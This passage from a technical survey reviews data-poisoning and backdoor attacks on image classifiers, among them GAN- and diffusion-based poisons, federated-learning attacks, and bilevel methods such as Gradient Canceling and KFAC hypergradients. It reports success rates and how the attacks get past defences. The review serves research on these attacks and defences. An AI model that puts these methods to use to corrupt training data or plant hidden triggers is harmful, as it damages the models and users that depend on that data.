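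Adding the trigger only to images that already belong to the target class avoids wrong labels but works poorly. Even with the trigger on a quarter of the target class, the attack succeeded more than 50% of the time for only one of the ten classes. A network can recognise a bird without the trigger, so it tends not to learn the trigger. Turner and colleagues therefore tried two ways of making the images harder to recognise before adding the trigger.

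One method uses a GAN trained on images of the target class and one other class. The attacker finds the input vectors from which the generator best reproduces an image of each class, then generates an image from a mixture of the two vectors. The result might be a frog that looks slightly like a horse. The other method perturbs an image directly, without a generator, using the gradient of a trained classifier to raise the loss on that image within a limit on the total change. Evasion attacks use the same kind of perturbation on test images. Neither method solves the bilevel problem, because neither calculates how the poisoned images will change the victim's model.

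Both methods worked better than the simple approach. The adversarial perturbation worked better than the GAN, especially when Turner and colleagues allowed larger changes. With 75 perturbed images (1.5% of the target class, or 0.15% of the training set), the success rate passed 50% for half the classes. Accuracy on clean test images did not visibly change.

Turner and colleagues suggest that the GAN did worse because its images were blurry. A network can learn to rely on the trigger when an image has few other clear features, yet ignore it on a sharp photograph of another class. Perturbed images contain features of a wrong class, so the network has to learn to rely on the trigger over those features. To test this explanation, the researchers added random noise to the poisoned images instead. A little noise generally strengthened the attack, but heavy noise, which destroys the original features,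 made it ineffective. These results are consistent with the explanation but do not prove it. This GAN had also learned only to imitate images, so the comparison does not cover generators trained to do damage.

Retests of the attack have given very different results. *HaS-Nets* (2020), which proposes a defence, tested what it describes as the GAN version by poisoning 25% of the target class. The attack succeeded 93% of the time on CIFAR-10 and 61% on Fashion-MNIST, and the defence cut these rates to 12% and 11%. In Schwarzschild and colleagues' benchmark, the attack succeeded only 1% of the time. Neither study repeated the comparison between GAN and perturbation, so the evidence for it comes only from Turner and colleagues' experiments.

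### DeepPoison

In *DeepPoison*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2021) trained a generator to hide features of one class inside images of another. On MNIST, for example, they added features of the digit 9 to images of 4s. A network trained on these images should mistake ordinary 9s for 4s, without any trigger. Chen and colleagues compare their method with backdoor attacks, but by the usual definition it is a targeted attack on a whole class.

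Their abstract describes one generator and two discriminators. The generator outputs a perturbation for a given image. One discriminator compares the poisoned image with the original and keeps the change small, and the other stands in for the victim's model and tests whether the poison works. In the method itself, however, the second discriminator is a feature extractor, a network that Chen and colleagues trained beforehand and then held fixed. The full objective is

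$$L_{\text{GAN}} + w_F\,L_{\text{features}} + w_P\,L_{\text{pixels}}.$$

The first term is the ordinary GAN objective. The second measures how far the poisoned image's features are from those the attacker wants to hide in it, and the third measures how much the pixels have changed. The weights $w_F$ and $w_P$ set the balance between effect and concealment. Unlike pGAN's classifier, DeepPoison's extractor stays fixed, so the objective doesn't model the victim's training.

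Chen and colleagues report that DeepPoison had a success rate of up to 91.74% on two collections of face photographs when 7% of the training images were poisoned. They also compare success rates before and after filtering the training data. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, the filter was an autoencoder that flagged images it reconstructed badly. On the face datasets, it was a clustering method that looked for groups of images with unusual internal features. After filtering, DeepPoison kept a high success rate, while attacks that paste a visible patch or watermark onto the image mostly failed. Enough poisoned images therefore got past the filters for DeepPoison to work, but the paper does not report how many the filters caught.

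The statistical support for DeepPoison's effectiveness is weaker than Chen and colleagues claim. They began with the hypothesis that DeepPoison was less effective than other stealthy attacks and rejected it when the p-value was above 0.05. By convention, a small p-value counts against a hypothesis, so seven of their eight comparisons give no grounds for rejecting theirs. The survey by Ramirez and colleagues also describes DeepPoison as having two discriminators and high resistance to defences, but the evidence for both comes from Chen and colleagues' own tests.

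### Altering a whole dataset

Turner's GAN and DeepPoison both leave the victim's training out of the generator's objective. Feng, Cai and Zhou (2019), in *Learning to Confuse*, put it back. Their generator $g_\xi$, with parameters $\xi$, is an autoencoder-like network that takes a clean image $x$ and outputs noise to add to it. The attacker solves

$$\max_{\xi} \sum_{(x,y)} L\big(f_{\theta^*(\xi)}(x),\,y\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \theta^*(\xi) \in \arg\min_{\theta} \sum_{(x,y)} L\big(f_{\theta}(x+g_\xi(x)),\,y\big),$$

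with a limit on how much the noise may change any pixel. This is the bilevel problem for an indiscriminate attack, except that the attacker adjusts the parameters of one generator instead of the pixels of each poisoned image. The classifier $f$ trains on the noisy images, and the generator tries to make that classifier do badly on the clean ones.

When Feng and colleagues alternated between updating the generator and the victim, neither converged. They therefore held the generator fixed while a simulated victim trained from random parameters, and recorded the victim's parameters along the way. At each recorded point, they calculated one further training step and differentiated the loss on clean images through it. This single-step unrolling includes the mixed derivative that Yang and colleagues had considered too difficult to calculate in 2017. Feng and colleagues repeated the procedure with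 500 simulated victims. MetaPoison took a similar approach a year later but optimised images directly.

Feng and colleagues altered every training image and kept the labels. They then trained new classifiers and tested them on clean images, repeating each experiment ten times.

| Dataset | Accuracy after clean training | Accuracy after poisoned training | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.32% | 0.25% | 10% |
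| CIFAR-10 | 77.28% | 28.77% | 10% |
| Two ImageNet classes | 88.5% | 54.2% | 50% |

The MNIST result is far below chance, so the network had learned to give wrong labels systematically. But Feng and colleagues allowed each MNIST pixel to change by up to 30% of the brightness range, compared with about 3% on CIFAR-10. MNIST accuracy dropped suddenly only once the limit passed 15%. The ImageNet experiment used just 100 test images, and its results varied widely between runs.

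A further experiment suggests why the method works. Feng and colleagues showed the poisoned classifiers only the noise that the generator had made for test images. The classifiers still recovered the correct label 95% of the time on MNIST and 73% on CIFAR-10. They had evidently learned to read the label from the noise, which clean images lack. The generator had never trained on these test images, so it could also process data that arrived later.

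The noise also worked on classifiers that the generator had not trained against, including other network designs, support vector machines and random forests (collections of decision trees). In another variant, where the attacker chose the mistakes, Feng and colleagues tried to make a network label each digit as the next one up, and it did so for 79.7% of the test images.

These results assume control of the entire dataset. Feng and colleagues have in mind an organisation that shares data for review or research but does not want the recipient to build a useful model from it. An outsider who can poison only part of the data should not expect such losses, and the same is true of the unlearnable examples that Lu and colleagues tested.

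*Generative Poisoning Using Random Discriminators* (2022) also reports that Feng and colleagues' code took ten days to train a generator on CIFAR-10, compared with two hours for the paper's own generator, ShortcutGen. Feng and colleagues' method took this long because it trains hundreds of simulated victims. The long training time weakens the usual argument that generators save computation, since they do so only when the attacker has enough images to process afterwards.

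### Federated learning

In federated learning, many participants, called clients, train one model without sharing their data. A server sends the current model to the clients, each client trains it on its own examples, and the server averages the models they send back. The server never sees the training data, so it cannot filter out outliers or have a person check the labels, and can only inspect the returned models for anything unusual. An attacker who controls a client can therefore use obviously bad data as long as the resulting model looks normal.

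An earlier attack, PoisonGAN, uses the shared model as the starting point for its discriminator. Its generator produces realistic extra examples, which the attacker then mislabels. *A Model Consistency-Based Countermeasure to GAN-Based Data Poisoning Attack in Federated Learning* (Sun, Gao and colleagues, 2024) introduces VagueGAN, which trains a GAN on the malicious client's own data but weakens the competition between generator and discriminator so that the output is vague and noisy. The client then replaces all its images with generated ones and keeps the labels.

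Sun and colleagues split the data among 60 clients, and the server combined ten of their models in each of 200 rounds. The following accuracies are for runs with 30% malicious clients and similar mixtures of classes across all clients. Because each malicious client replaced its whole dataset, VagueGAN and the random noise altered roughly 30% of all the training data in place.

| Dataset | No attack | Label flipping | Heavy random noise | VagueGAN |
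|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 98.73% | 98.11% | 98.11% | 97.46% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 87.97% | 85.48% | 85.56% | 84.77% |
| CIFAR-10 | 76.28% | 72.85% | 73.11% | 71.93% |
| CIFAR-100 | 55.71% | 46.68% | 48.58% | 39.38% |
| Mini-ImageNet | 49.25% | 42.01% | 36.17% | 29.35% |

VagueGAN lowered accuracy the most on every dataset. Random noise is the fairer comparison, because label flipping changed only the examples of certain classes. On the three easier datasets, VagueGAN lowered accuracy by at most slightly over one percentage point more than noise did, despite the large share of malicious clients. The gap reached 7 to 9 points on the two harder datasets. Adding PoisonGAN's extra examples to the label-flipping attack lowered accuracy by at most about 0.6 points and slightly raised it on CIFAR-100. With 5% of the clients malicious, VagueGAN lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 1.3 points.

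Two existing defences, PCA and UMAP, compress each client's model to a point in two dimensions and look for outliers. VagueGAN's models lay closer to the honest ones than the other attacks' models did, which makes them harder to find this way. Sun and colleagues' own defence follows each client over many rounds and measures how widely its models spread, because a client that trains on the output of one GAN sends back unusually similar models. In one run the normal spread was 5.55, while the clients that stood out most had spreads between 0.92 and 1.35.

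The defence needs at least one client that the server trusts completely. Sun and colleagues claim that the spread reveals GAN-based attacks when the attacker uses the same GAN throughout. One group designed both the attack and the defence that catches it, so the result does not show how well the defence would work against other GANs.

Researchers still use GANs against federated learning. *Temporal Analysis of Adversarial Attacks in Federated Learning* (2025) includes an attack in which a GAN uses the shared updates to imitate other clients' training data, then poisons later rounds with the imitations. In *PoiCGAN*, Liu, Lv and colleagues (2026) attack systems that inspect industrial products for defects. They use a conditional GAN, which receives a class label and normally produces an image of that class. During training, they also give the discriminator images with the wrong labels. The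 generator learns to produce an image of one class when given another class's label, so its output is already mislabelled. A person might notice the wrong labels by looking at the images, but clients never send the images to the server.

Liu and colleagues report that their attack's success rate was on average 83.97% higher than that of the attacks they compared it with, and that it still worked against three defences. Accuracy on the main task fell by up to 8.87%, which an owner might well notice, although Liu and colleagues criticise older attacks for lowering accuracy too visibly. The figures come only from their own tests.

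### Diffusion models as a starting point for optimisation

Other recent attacks on image datasets have replaced the GAN with a diffusion model. This kind of model learns to remove random noise from images, and creates a new image by starting from pure noise and removing it in many small steps. An additional objective can guide the image towards a desired property at each step, without retraining the model.

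In *Generating Potent Poisons and Backdoors from Scratch with Guided Diffusion*, Souri, Bansal and colleagues (2024) used a guided diffusion model to produce better starting images for gradient matching, which normally starts from randomly chosen training images. Some images suit an attack much better than others. They guided the model weakly with the gradient-matching objective, so that it produced natural-looking images of the right class that were already close to effective poison. They then ran the usual optimisation on those images and kept the ones with the lowest attack loss.

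They compared this with gradient matching that starts from natural images. In the backdoor tests, they compared it with Sleeper Agent, a 2022 attack that also matches gradients and keeps the trigger out of the training data. Pixels could change by up to 16 brightness levels, and poisoned images replaced clean ones.

| Goal and dataset | Poisoned images (share of total) | Starting from natural images | Starting from guided diffusion |
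|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted, CIFAR-10 | 25 (0.05%) | 0% | 30% |
| Targeted, CIFAR-10 | 50 (0.1%) | 20% | 70% |
| Targeted, ImageNet | 50 (0.004%) | 0% | 50% |
| Targeted, ImageNet | 100 (0.008%) | 20% | 80% |
| Backdoor, CIFAR-10 | 25 (0.05%) | 13% | 35% |
| Backdoor, CIFAR-10 | 50 (0.1%) | 29% | 48% |

The targeted rates are all multiples of 10%, which is consistent with ten targets per setting, so small differences between them mean little. The improvement is still large and appears in every row, but it shrinks under stricter conditions. When Souri and colleagues halved the permitted pixel change, 50 poisoned images succeeded against 10% of CIFAR-10 targets. Against MobileNet-V2, a design the attacker had not used, 100 poisoned images succeeded in 14% of cases.

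Souri and colleagues use both perturbation and generation, so these results do not overturn Turner and colleagues' finding that perturbation works better than generation. When Souri and colleagues retested Turner's attack with 50 poisoned images, it succeeded less than 1% of the time.

At least two of the seven defences that Souri and colleagues tested weakened their attack considerably, although they say it bypasses all seven. Spectral Signatures, a filter that removes images with unusual internal representations, cut the backdoor's success rate from 48% to 16% and lowered clean accuracy by two points. Training on blends of pairs of images reduced the targeted attack's success rate from 70% to 40%. Neural Cleanse, which tries to reconstruct the trigger from the finished model, had no effect. The researchers chose settings to preserve clean accuracy and note that stricter ones can weaken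 attacks much further but reduce accuracy more.

Human annotators correctly classified 96.8% of the generated images and 93% of natural CIFAR-10 images. However, they saw the generated images before the final optimisation, so the test does not cover the finished poison. The attack is also resource-intensive, because it needs a diffusion model trained on all or most of the victim's dataset and discards many of the images it generates. The researchers made the comparison with gradient matching themselves, and several of them had worked on that method.

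### Backdoors in generated training data

Developers with little data increasingly use diffusion models to produce extra training images, which gives attackers another way to insert a backdoor. *Invisible Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks for Generative Data Augmentation* (Xiang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) first tested existing clean-label backdoor attacks on such images and found that most worked less well than on natural photographs. The average success rate of COMBAT, a 2024 attack, fell from 23% to 8%, while Turner's attack averaged about 2% on both kinds of image.

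Xiang and colleagues base their explanation on Turner and colleagues' idea that a model learns a backdoor when the poisoned images are hard to recognise without the trigger. They measured how confident a clean model remained in the correct class after the attacker added a trigger. On a ten-class subset of ImageNet, this confidence was 0.33 for natural images and 0.45 for generated ones. Confidence explains only part of the problem, however, because it hardly differed on photographs of pets, at 0.29 and 0.30, yet COMBAT's success rate there also fell from 18% to 4%.

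Xiang and colleagues' own attack, InvLBA, adds the trigger during image generation. The image generator Stable Diffusion works on a compressed representation of each image. They learned one fixed change to this representation that makes a surrogate classifier assign the finished image to the target class. They applied the change while generating some of the extra images for that class, so those images still had correct labels.

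The poisoned images made up 20% of the target class, counting both original and generated images. In a dataset with ten equal classes, that is 2% of the total. Across six small datasets, the attack succeeded 72% of the time on average, with almost no change in clean accuracy. The success rate ranged from 98% on a reduced CIFAR-10 to 40% on a dataset of 196 kinds of car. It was at least 50% on three network designs other than the surrogate's.

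Purifying the training images with another diffusion model lowered the attack's success rates on three datasets by 16 to 21 percentage points but left them all above 50%. Neural Cleanse did not flag the poisoned models. Xiang and colleagues also asked 20 people to find the poisoned image in groups of five. They chose wrongly 80.2% of the time, almost exactly the rate expected from guessing. Xiang and colleagues ran all these tests themselves, and the datasets were small, with only 100 original images per class in three of the six. They did not test whether the attack works as well when a developer adds generated images to a large natural dataset.

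## Bilevel and GAN-based attacks on the same benchmark, 2022–2023

The published results for pGAN and the bilevel attacks could not show which approach does more damage. pGAN's main results came from two-class problems with up to 40% of the training images poisoned, while the back-gradient attack was tested on all ten digits with just under 6% poisoned. Both used only 1,000 training images. In 2022 Lu and colleagues tested several existing attacks under the same conditions, along with a new attack of their own that trains a generator with hypergradients.

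### A common test

Earlier studies also differed in what they assumed the attacker knew. Some gave the attacker the test data, while a simple label-flip attack needs only the training data. Lu and colleagues chose a "training-only" attacker, who lacks only the test data.

The experiments used the full MNIST and CIFAR-10 datasets with all ten classes. The poisoning budget was 3% of the clean set, which for MNIST was 1,260 poisoned images added to 42,000 clean ones. Each attack was evaluated by training a new model from scratch on the clean and poisoned images together, with the same settings as for the clean model, and measuring the fall in test accuracy. The models attacked on MNIST were logistic regression, a plain network with three fully connected layers, and a small convolutional network.

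These conditions are harder for an attacker than the earlier ones, since some attacks weaken as the training set grows. They also ruled out a few attacks, including the original one on support vector machines, which works only on convex models with two classes.

### The total gradient

Lu and colleagues simulate the victim in the Stackelberg game, where the attacker moves first. In each round, the attacker changes the poisoned images to raise the victim's loss on validation data, and the victim then takes 20 ordinary training steps on the clean and poisoned images.

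The attacker updates the images using the total gradient. This is the implicit hypergradient from the convex case, with the Hessian $H$ and the mixed derivative $M$ evaluated at the victim's current parameters instead of at a minimum.

The attack avoids forming the inverse Hessian by solving the linear system $Hv = \nabla_\theta L_{\text{val}}$ with conjugate gradient, which starts from a guess at $v$ and corrects it step by step. Each correction requires only the product of $H$ with a single vector, as in Koh and Liang's approximation. One more differentiation gives $M^\top v$, so the attacker never has to store $H$ or $M$.

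The attacker trains an autoencoder that takes a genuine image and its label and outputs an altered image with the same label, rather than adjusting the pixels of each poisoned image separately. The attacker uses the chain rule to propagate the total gradient from the poisoned images to the autoencoder's parameters, so each update changes all the poisoned images together. Training time does not depend on the poisoning budget, whereas the back-gradient attack takes longer with every point it adds.

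The method combines a generator with a bilevel objective, but it is not a GAN because it has no discriminator. Lu and colleagues instead pretrain the autoencoder to reproduce its input, so the attack starts from images that look genuine, though nothing in the objective keeps them looking genuine afterwards.

### Results on MNIST

The table gives the fall in test accuracy in percentage points. In the min-max attack, the attacker and victim share one loss. The improved version steers the optimisation towards a model the attacker chose in advance.

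| Attack | Logistic regression | Plain network | Convolutional network | Hours, convolutional network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total gradient | 2.79 | 1.50 | 1.11 | 75 |
| pGAN | 2.52 | 1.09 | 0.74 | not reported |
| Back-gradient | 2.53 | 0.37 | 0.09 | 2,153 |
| Improved min-max | 2.79 | 0.22 | 0.06 | 246 |
| Label flipping | 1.52 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0 |
| Total gradient, after loss filter | 2.56 | 1.49 | 1.10 | – |
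| pGAN, after loss filter | 2.49 | 1.07 | 0.73 | – |

All the optimised attacks did similar damage on logistic regression, but on the neural networks the back-gradient attack had almost no effect, while the two attacks that use generators still had some. pGAN lowered the convolutional network's accuracy about eight times as much as the back-gradient attack did, even though its generator does not use the loss on clean data. A bilevel objective is evidently not enough by itself. The back-gradient attack computes its 1,260 points one at a time, so they may have little combined effect on a network that can fit each of them without changing its predictions much elsewhere.

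The total-gradient attack's advantage over pGAN is smaller and less certain. On the convolutional network it amounts to 37 of the 10,000 test images. Lu and colleagues ran both attacks themselves, and the total-gradient attack is their own. They tested pGAN only on MNIST and do not report its stealth weight, which strongly affected the damage in the original pGAN experiments. They repeated the total-gradient attack three times, with standard deviations of at most 0.07 points, but give no standard deviation for pGAN.

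The loss filter made almost no difference on the neural networks. On logistic regression, it reduced the effect of the total-gradient attack by 0.23 points and that of pGAN by only 0.03, which left the two attacks nearly equal. pGAN's discriminator may have helped its images pass the filter there, but on the neural networks the total-gradient images passed just as well without a discriminator.

All the drops in accuracy are small. The convolutional network classified 99.13% of the test images correctly after clean training and 98.02% after the strongest attack. The number of errors more than doubled, from 87 to 198, but an owner who saw only the 98.02% figure might not suspect anything.

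The running times differ much more, with the total-gradient attack running 16 to 29 times faster than the back-gradient attack, depending on the model. Lu and colleagues give no running time for pGAN, so their comparison does not show whether dropping the hypergradient saves computation when both attacks use a generator.

### CIFAR-10

The back-gradient attack needed too much computation for CIFAR-10, so Lu and colleagues compared their method with MetaPoison, which they adapted from its usual goal of misclassifying one image. The budget was again 3% of the clean set.

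| Model | Clean accuracy | Drop, total gradient | Drop, MetaPoison | Hours, total gradient / MetaPoison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network | 69.44% | 4.29 | 1.13 | 42 / 35 |
| ResNet-18 | 94.95% | 5.54 | 2.05 | 162 / 108 |

MetaPoison's reported accuracy drop is 1.13, but the accuracies printed beside it imply 1.30. The ranking is the same either way. MetaPoison was faster, as expected of a method that unrolls only two steps. Lu and colleagues split the data into eight parts and ran the total-gradient attack on eight GPUs at once, so if MetaPoison used fewer processors, the difference in hours understates how much less computation it needed. The total-gradient attack's larger accuracy drops show that it is better suited to indiscriminate poisoning, but they don't count against MetaPoison as a targeted attack, which is what its designers intended.

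Both networks lost more accuracy than any of the neural networks had on MNIST, so the damage depends on the dataset as well as the attack. It was still modest for a week of computation. Lu and colleagues had hoped for a drop far larger than the poisoning budget, which theory suggests is possible in simpler problems.

### Why the total-gradient attack works

Lu and colleagues changed one part of the method at a time and repeated the MNIST tests. A negative drop means that accuracy rose.

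| Version | Logistic regression | Plain network | Convolutional network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 2.79 | 1.50 | 1.11 |
| Attacker and victim share one loss | 0.02 | −0.03 | −0.42 |
| Autoencoder not trained beforehand | 0.26 | 0.57 | 0.41 |
| Victim moves first | 2.56 | 1.06 | 0.47 |

The attack fails completely when attacker and victim share one loss, the simplification that Lu and colleagues object to. The evidence is slightly weaker than it looks, because the two neural-network figures are identical to those the paper reports for the original min-max attack and may come from the same runs. Either way, they support measuring damage on separate validation data.

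Pretraining the autoencoder made the attack two to eleven times as strong. Lu and colleagues conclude that poisoned images need to resemble genuine ones, but in pGAN such resemblance reduces the damage. Both findings can hold if pretraining helps by giving the optimisation a better starting point. An untrained autoencoder outputs noise-like images, and optimisation may never reach a harmful set from there. The experiment does not separate the effect of the images' appearance from that of the starting point.

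The simulated victim also has to train during the attack. When it took no training steps, the drop was only 0.05 points on logistic regression and 0.02 on the plain network. Giving the attacker about ten times as much computation raised the drops to 3.06 and 1.71, so the standard version had not found the most harmful poisoned points available.

A transfer test gives further evidence of this. Poisoned images computed against the convolutional network lowered the accuracy of logistic regression by 3.22 points, more than the 2.79 points from images computed against logistic regression itself. Images computed against logistic regression lowered the accuracy of the plain and convolutional networks by only 0.12 and 0.27 points.

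Of three further defences, SEVER weakened the attack most. It removes training points with unusual gradients, and it reduced the drops from 2.79, 1.50 and 1.11 points to 2.13, 1.32 and 0.98. At least three-quarters of each drop remained, though Lu and colleagues call the reduction significant. A filter based on influence functions had a clear effect only on logistic regression, and a form of training on randomly perturbed images had almost no effect.

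### Gradient Canceling

Small drops in accuracy could mean that poisoning has a natural limit or that the attacks were poor. Lu, Kamath and Yu (2023) tried to find out which in *Exploring the Limits of Model-Targeted Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks*. They began by comparing poisoning with directly overwriting a trained model's parameters. On MNIST, the total-gradient attack had moved the convolutional network's parameters by 74% of their original size and lowered its accuracy by 1.11 points. Overwriting them with a change of only 50% lowered accuracy by 24.78 points. This showed that much worse models lie close to the clean one, but left open whether training on poisoned data can produce them.

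Their attack, Gradient Canceling, reverses the usual order. The attacker first chooses a set of bad parameters $\theta$, in most of the experiments by the overwriting method, and then looks for data that make those parameters a stationary point of training. If $g_{\text{clean}}$ is the average gradient of the training loss over the clean data at $\theta$, $g_{\text{poison}}$ the average over the poisoned data, and $\varepsilon$ the budget as a share of the clean set, the attacker minimises

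$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\big\| g_{\text{clean}} + \varepsilon\, g_{\text{poison}} \big\|^2 .$$

When this quantity reaches zero, the gradients from the clean and poisoned data cancel, so training no longer moves a model that has reached $\theta$. The attacker keeps the parameters fixed throughout and therefore needs neither an inverse Hessian nor a simulated training run. In the experiments, the attack changed the images but not their labels.

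In the line example from the convex case, the clean points (1, 1) and (2, 2) produce a slope of 1, but the attacker wants a slope of −1. At that slope, the gradients of the clean points add up to −10, so the poisoned point has to contribute +10. The point (1, −11) does this, and refitting the line to all three points gives a slope of −1.

### The threshold on the budget

In linear regression the attacker can reach any target with any budget, however small, by moving the poisoned points further out. Classification is different, because a point that a classifier already gets right with confidence exerts almost no pull. For logistic regression with two classes, let $t$ be the score that the target model gives a poisoned point, positive if the model agrees with the point's label. The point's contribution along the direction of $\theta$ is then

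$$-\frac{t}{1+e^{t}},$$

which never falls below about −0.278. If the clean data contribute a positive amount in that direction, each poisoned point can cancel only so much of it. The budget therefore has to be at least

$$\tau = \max\left\{\frac{\langle \theta,\, g_{\text{clean}}\rangle}{0.278},\; 0\right\}.$$

No poisoned data can produce the target model when the poisoning budget is below the threshold $\tau$, but suitable data exist above it if the attacker can choose any features. Computing $\tau$ takes one pass over the clean data and no training. On a small artificial dataset, Lu and colleagues found that the attack cut accuracy from 100% to zero once the budget reached $\tau$, but not below it.

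A classifier with one weight $w$, which predicts the sign of $wx$, shows how much the features matter. Half of the clean examples lie at $x = 1$ with the label +1, and half lie at $x = -1$ with the label −1. Every negative weight misclassifies all of them, so the three targets below are equally harmful. Poisoning budgets are given as fractions of the clean set's size.

| Target weight | Smallest budget, any features | Distance of those poisoned points from zero | Smallest budget, features between −1 and 1 |
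|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 263% | 1.28 | 272% |
| −0.1 | 19% | 12.8 | 111% |
| −0.01 | 1.8% | 128 | 101% |

A small weight gives the same wrong answers as a large one but with less confidence, and the clean data counteract it less. The attacker therefore needs only a few poisoned points if they lie far outside the clean data. If they must stay within the clean range, the attacker needs more poisoned points than there are clean ones, so a low threshold is dangerous only when feature values are unbounded.

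On MNIST, when Lu and colleagues halved the target parameters for logistic regression, the threshold fell from 115% to 54%, and the drop in accuracy at a 3% budget rose from 22.97 to 44.11 points. When they instead clipped the poisoned images to the range of the clean ones, the drop was 11.28 points rather than about 23. Clipping also reduced the drop from 6.10 to 3.25 points on the plain network and from 9.55 to 5.87 on the convolutional one. The clipped results are more realistic for an attacker who has to submit ordinary image files.

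### How much damage Gradient Canceling does

Lu and colleagues compared the attack with the total-gradient attack and with a version of gradient matching adapted to reduce overall accuracy. The table gives accuracy drops in percentage points at budgets of 3% and 100% of the clean set, without clipping. The "target" column gives the drop that the attacker's chosen parameters would cause.

| Model and dataset | Total gradient | Gradient matching | Gradient Canceling | Target | Threshold |
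|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, MNIST | 2.79 / 8.97 | 3.33 / 12.13 | 22.97 / 67.01 | 70.87 | 115% |
| Plain network, MNIST | 1.50 / 5.49 | 2.82 / 4.03 | 6.10 / 12.05 | 20.03 | 248% |
| Convolutional network, MNIST | 1.11 / 4.76 | 2.01 / 6.94 | 9.55 / 23.80 | 24.78 | 98% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 5.54 / 17.21 | 6.01 / 9.80 | 13.73 / 18.33 | 21.69 | 129% |
| ResNet-34, TinyImageNet | 4.42 / 14.33 | 5.53 / 10.85 | 13.22 / 20.15 | 24.77 | 108% |

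At the 3% budget, Gradient Canceling did two to nine times as much damage as the total gradient. The small drops of 2022 were therefore largely due to poor optimisation. Gradient matching, which needs neither unrolling nor a Hessian, also beat the total gradient on every model at this budget. Replacing random clean MNIST images instead of adding to them made little difference at 3%, increasing the drops by at most 0.25 points.

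Keeping the poisoned share below the threshold for one bad model does not guarantee that accuracy is safe. The threshold applies to reaching the exact target parameters, and an attacker who only wants low accuracy can settle for a model close to them. At a budget of 10%, far below the listed threshold of 115%, Gradient Canceling lowered the accuracy of logistic regression by 63.83 points out of a possible 70.87.

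The listed values are not strict minimums either. They come from the two-class formula, which Lu and colleagues preferred because it predicted their results better. The limit they prove for ten classes is about four times lower. In one of their own results, the total-gradient attack had produced a poisoned logistic regression model with a budget of 100%, below the 233% threshold the paper lists for that model.

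For neural networks, the theory gives only a necessary condition, so a budget above the threshold does not guarantee that suitable data exist. Even with a perfect stationary point, training from random parameters may end elsewhere. Lu and colleagues retrained every model from scratch before measuring the drops, so the attack did work in practice. They used the same random seed for all the attacks, which makes the comparison fair but does not show how much the results vary between seeds. The attacker also knew the clean data and the victim's architecture.

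SEVER again helped more than the other data filters tested. At the 3% budget, it reduced the accuracy drop on the convolutional network from 9.55 to 5.55 points. Clipping made the poisoned images weaker but harder to remove. The clipped version still lowered accuracy by 4.36 points after SEVER, about four times the drop that the total gradient attack had caused with no defence.

### Cheaper hypergradients, 2026

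Gradient Canceling needs a target model, whereas a bilevel attack optimises the damage directly. The most computationally demanding part of a bilevel attack is solving a linear system with conjugate gradient at every attacker step. *Efficient Bilevel Optimization with KFAC-Based Hypergradients* replaces that calculation with Kronecker-factored approximate curvature (KFAC), a technique developed to speed up neural network training.

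KFAC treats each layer of the network separately. For a layer with weights $W$, it approximates the block of the Hessian that belongs to those weights by a Kronecker product of two small matrices, in which every entry of the first multiplies a full copy of the second:

$$H_W \approx B \otimes A, \qquad (B \otimes A)^{-1} = B^{-1} \otimes A^{-1}.$$

$A$ contains the average pairwise products of the layer's inputs, and $B$ contains those of the gradients of the loss at the layer's outputs. The attacker can invert the large block by inverting only these two small matrices. A layer with 784 inputs and 784 outputs has about 615,000 weights, so its block of the Hessian has about 378 billion entries, while $A$ and $B$ together have 1.2 million.

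The saving comes from several simplifications. KFAC ignores interactions between layers, replaces an average of products with a product of averages, and swaps the Hessian for a related matrix that never has negative curvature. It also adds damping, as Koh and Liang did. Conjugate gradient would be more accurate if it ran long enough, but attackers usually stop it after a few steps. In a linear regression test with 500 parameters, the relative error in the inverse was 7.8% after ten steps of conjugate gradient and 0.8% with KFAC. The test favours KFAC because KFAC's factorisation is exact for linear regression.

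The paper reran the total-gradient task at a budget of 3% and averaged the results over five runs. BOME, the third method in the table, avoids second derivatives by rewriting the bilevel problem as a single constrained problem.

| Model and dataset | Drop, total gradient / KFAC / BOME (points) | Hours, total gradient / KFAC / BOME |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, MNIST | 2.78 / 5.40 / 2.22 | 0.7 / 0.4 / 0.4 |
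| Plain network, MNIST | 1.48 / 3.99 / 1.63 | 7.3 / 3.2 / 3.0 |
| Convolutional network, CIFAR-10 | 2.04 / 3.44 / 2.15 | 21.5 / 6.2 / 5.9 |

KFAC increased the damage on all three models and cut the running time by 40% to 70%. The two MNIST baselines closely match the 2022 figures, which is a useful check, though not a fully independent one because Yaoliang Yu co-wrote all three papers. The CIFAR-10 baseline does not match. Lu and colleagues had reported a drop of 4.29 points for their convolutional network, more than KFAC achieved here. The clean accuracies also differ, at 69.44% and 64.30%, so the two studies probably used different networks or training settings. KFAC therefore improved on a rerun of the earlier attack, but the result does not establish a new record on CIFAR-10.

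The results table also omits Gradient Canceling. At the same budget, the method's published drops are 22.97 points on logistic regression and 6.10 on the plain network, both larger than KFAC's. When images are clipped to keep the poisoned pixels within the normal range, the drops shrink to 11.28 and 3.25, and the drop on the plain network is then smaller than KFAC's.

*Efficient Bilevel Optimization with KFAC-Based Hypergradients* also reports an experiment on unlearnable examples, for which the attacker alters all of CIFAR-10. A ResNet-18 trained on the altered data reached 42.33% accuracy when the attack computed hypergradients with KFAC, and 78.23% when it used conjugate gradient. A simpler method without bilevel optimisation, which adds noise that makes the training images easier to fit, reduced accuracy to 32.71%. It took less than half an hour, compared with 3.8 hours for the KFAC attack.

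## Gradients through the whole training run, 2024–2026

Differentiating through a neural network's full training run took too much memory, so attackers who used hypergradients had always either assumed that training had reached a minimum or differentiated through a shortened run. In *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2025) found a way to differentiate through the full run and used the resulting hypergradient, which they call a metagradient, to poison an image classifier.

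### Replaying the run

Unrolling needs the state of training at every step, which includes the network's parameters and any running averages kept by the optimiser. Differentiating through training directly also stores the result of every small operation, which takes terabytes of memory even for a network trained on MNIST. Storing only one state per step takes less memory, but still too much for a large model. Running training in reverse, as in back-gradient optimisation, recovers the earlier states only approximately.

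Engstrom and colleagues' algorithm, REPLAY, runs training forwards again instead. It divides the run into $k$ segments and saves only the state at the start of each. To work backwards, it returns to the start of the last segment, trains through it again and divides it in the same way, until it has $k$ consecutive states in memory. It differentiates through those steps, deletes the states and regenerates the ones before them. For a run of $T$ steps, this takes roughly

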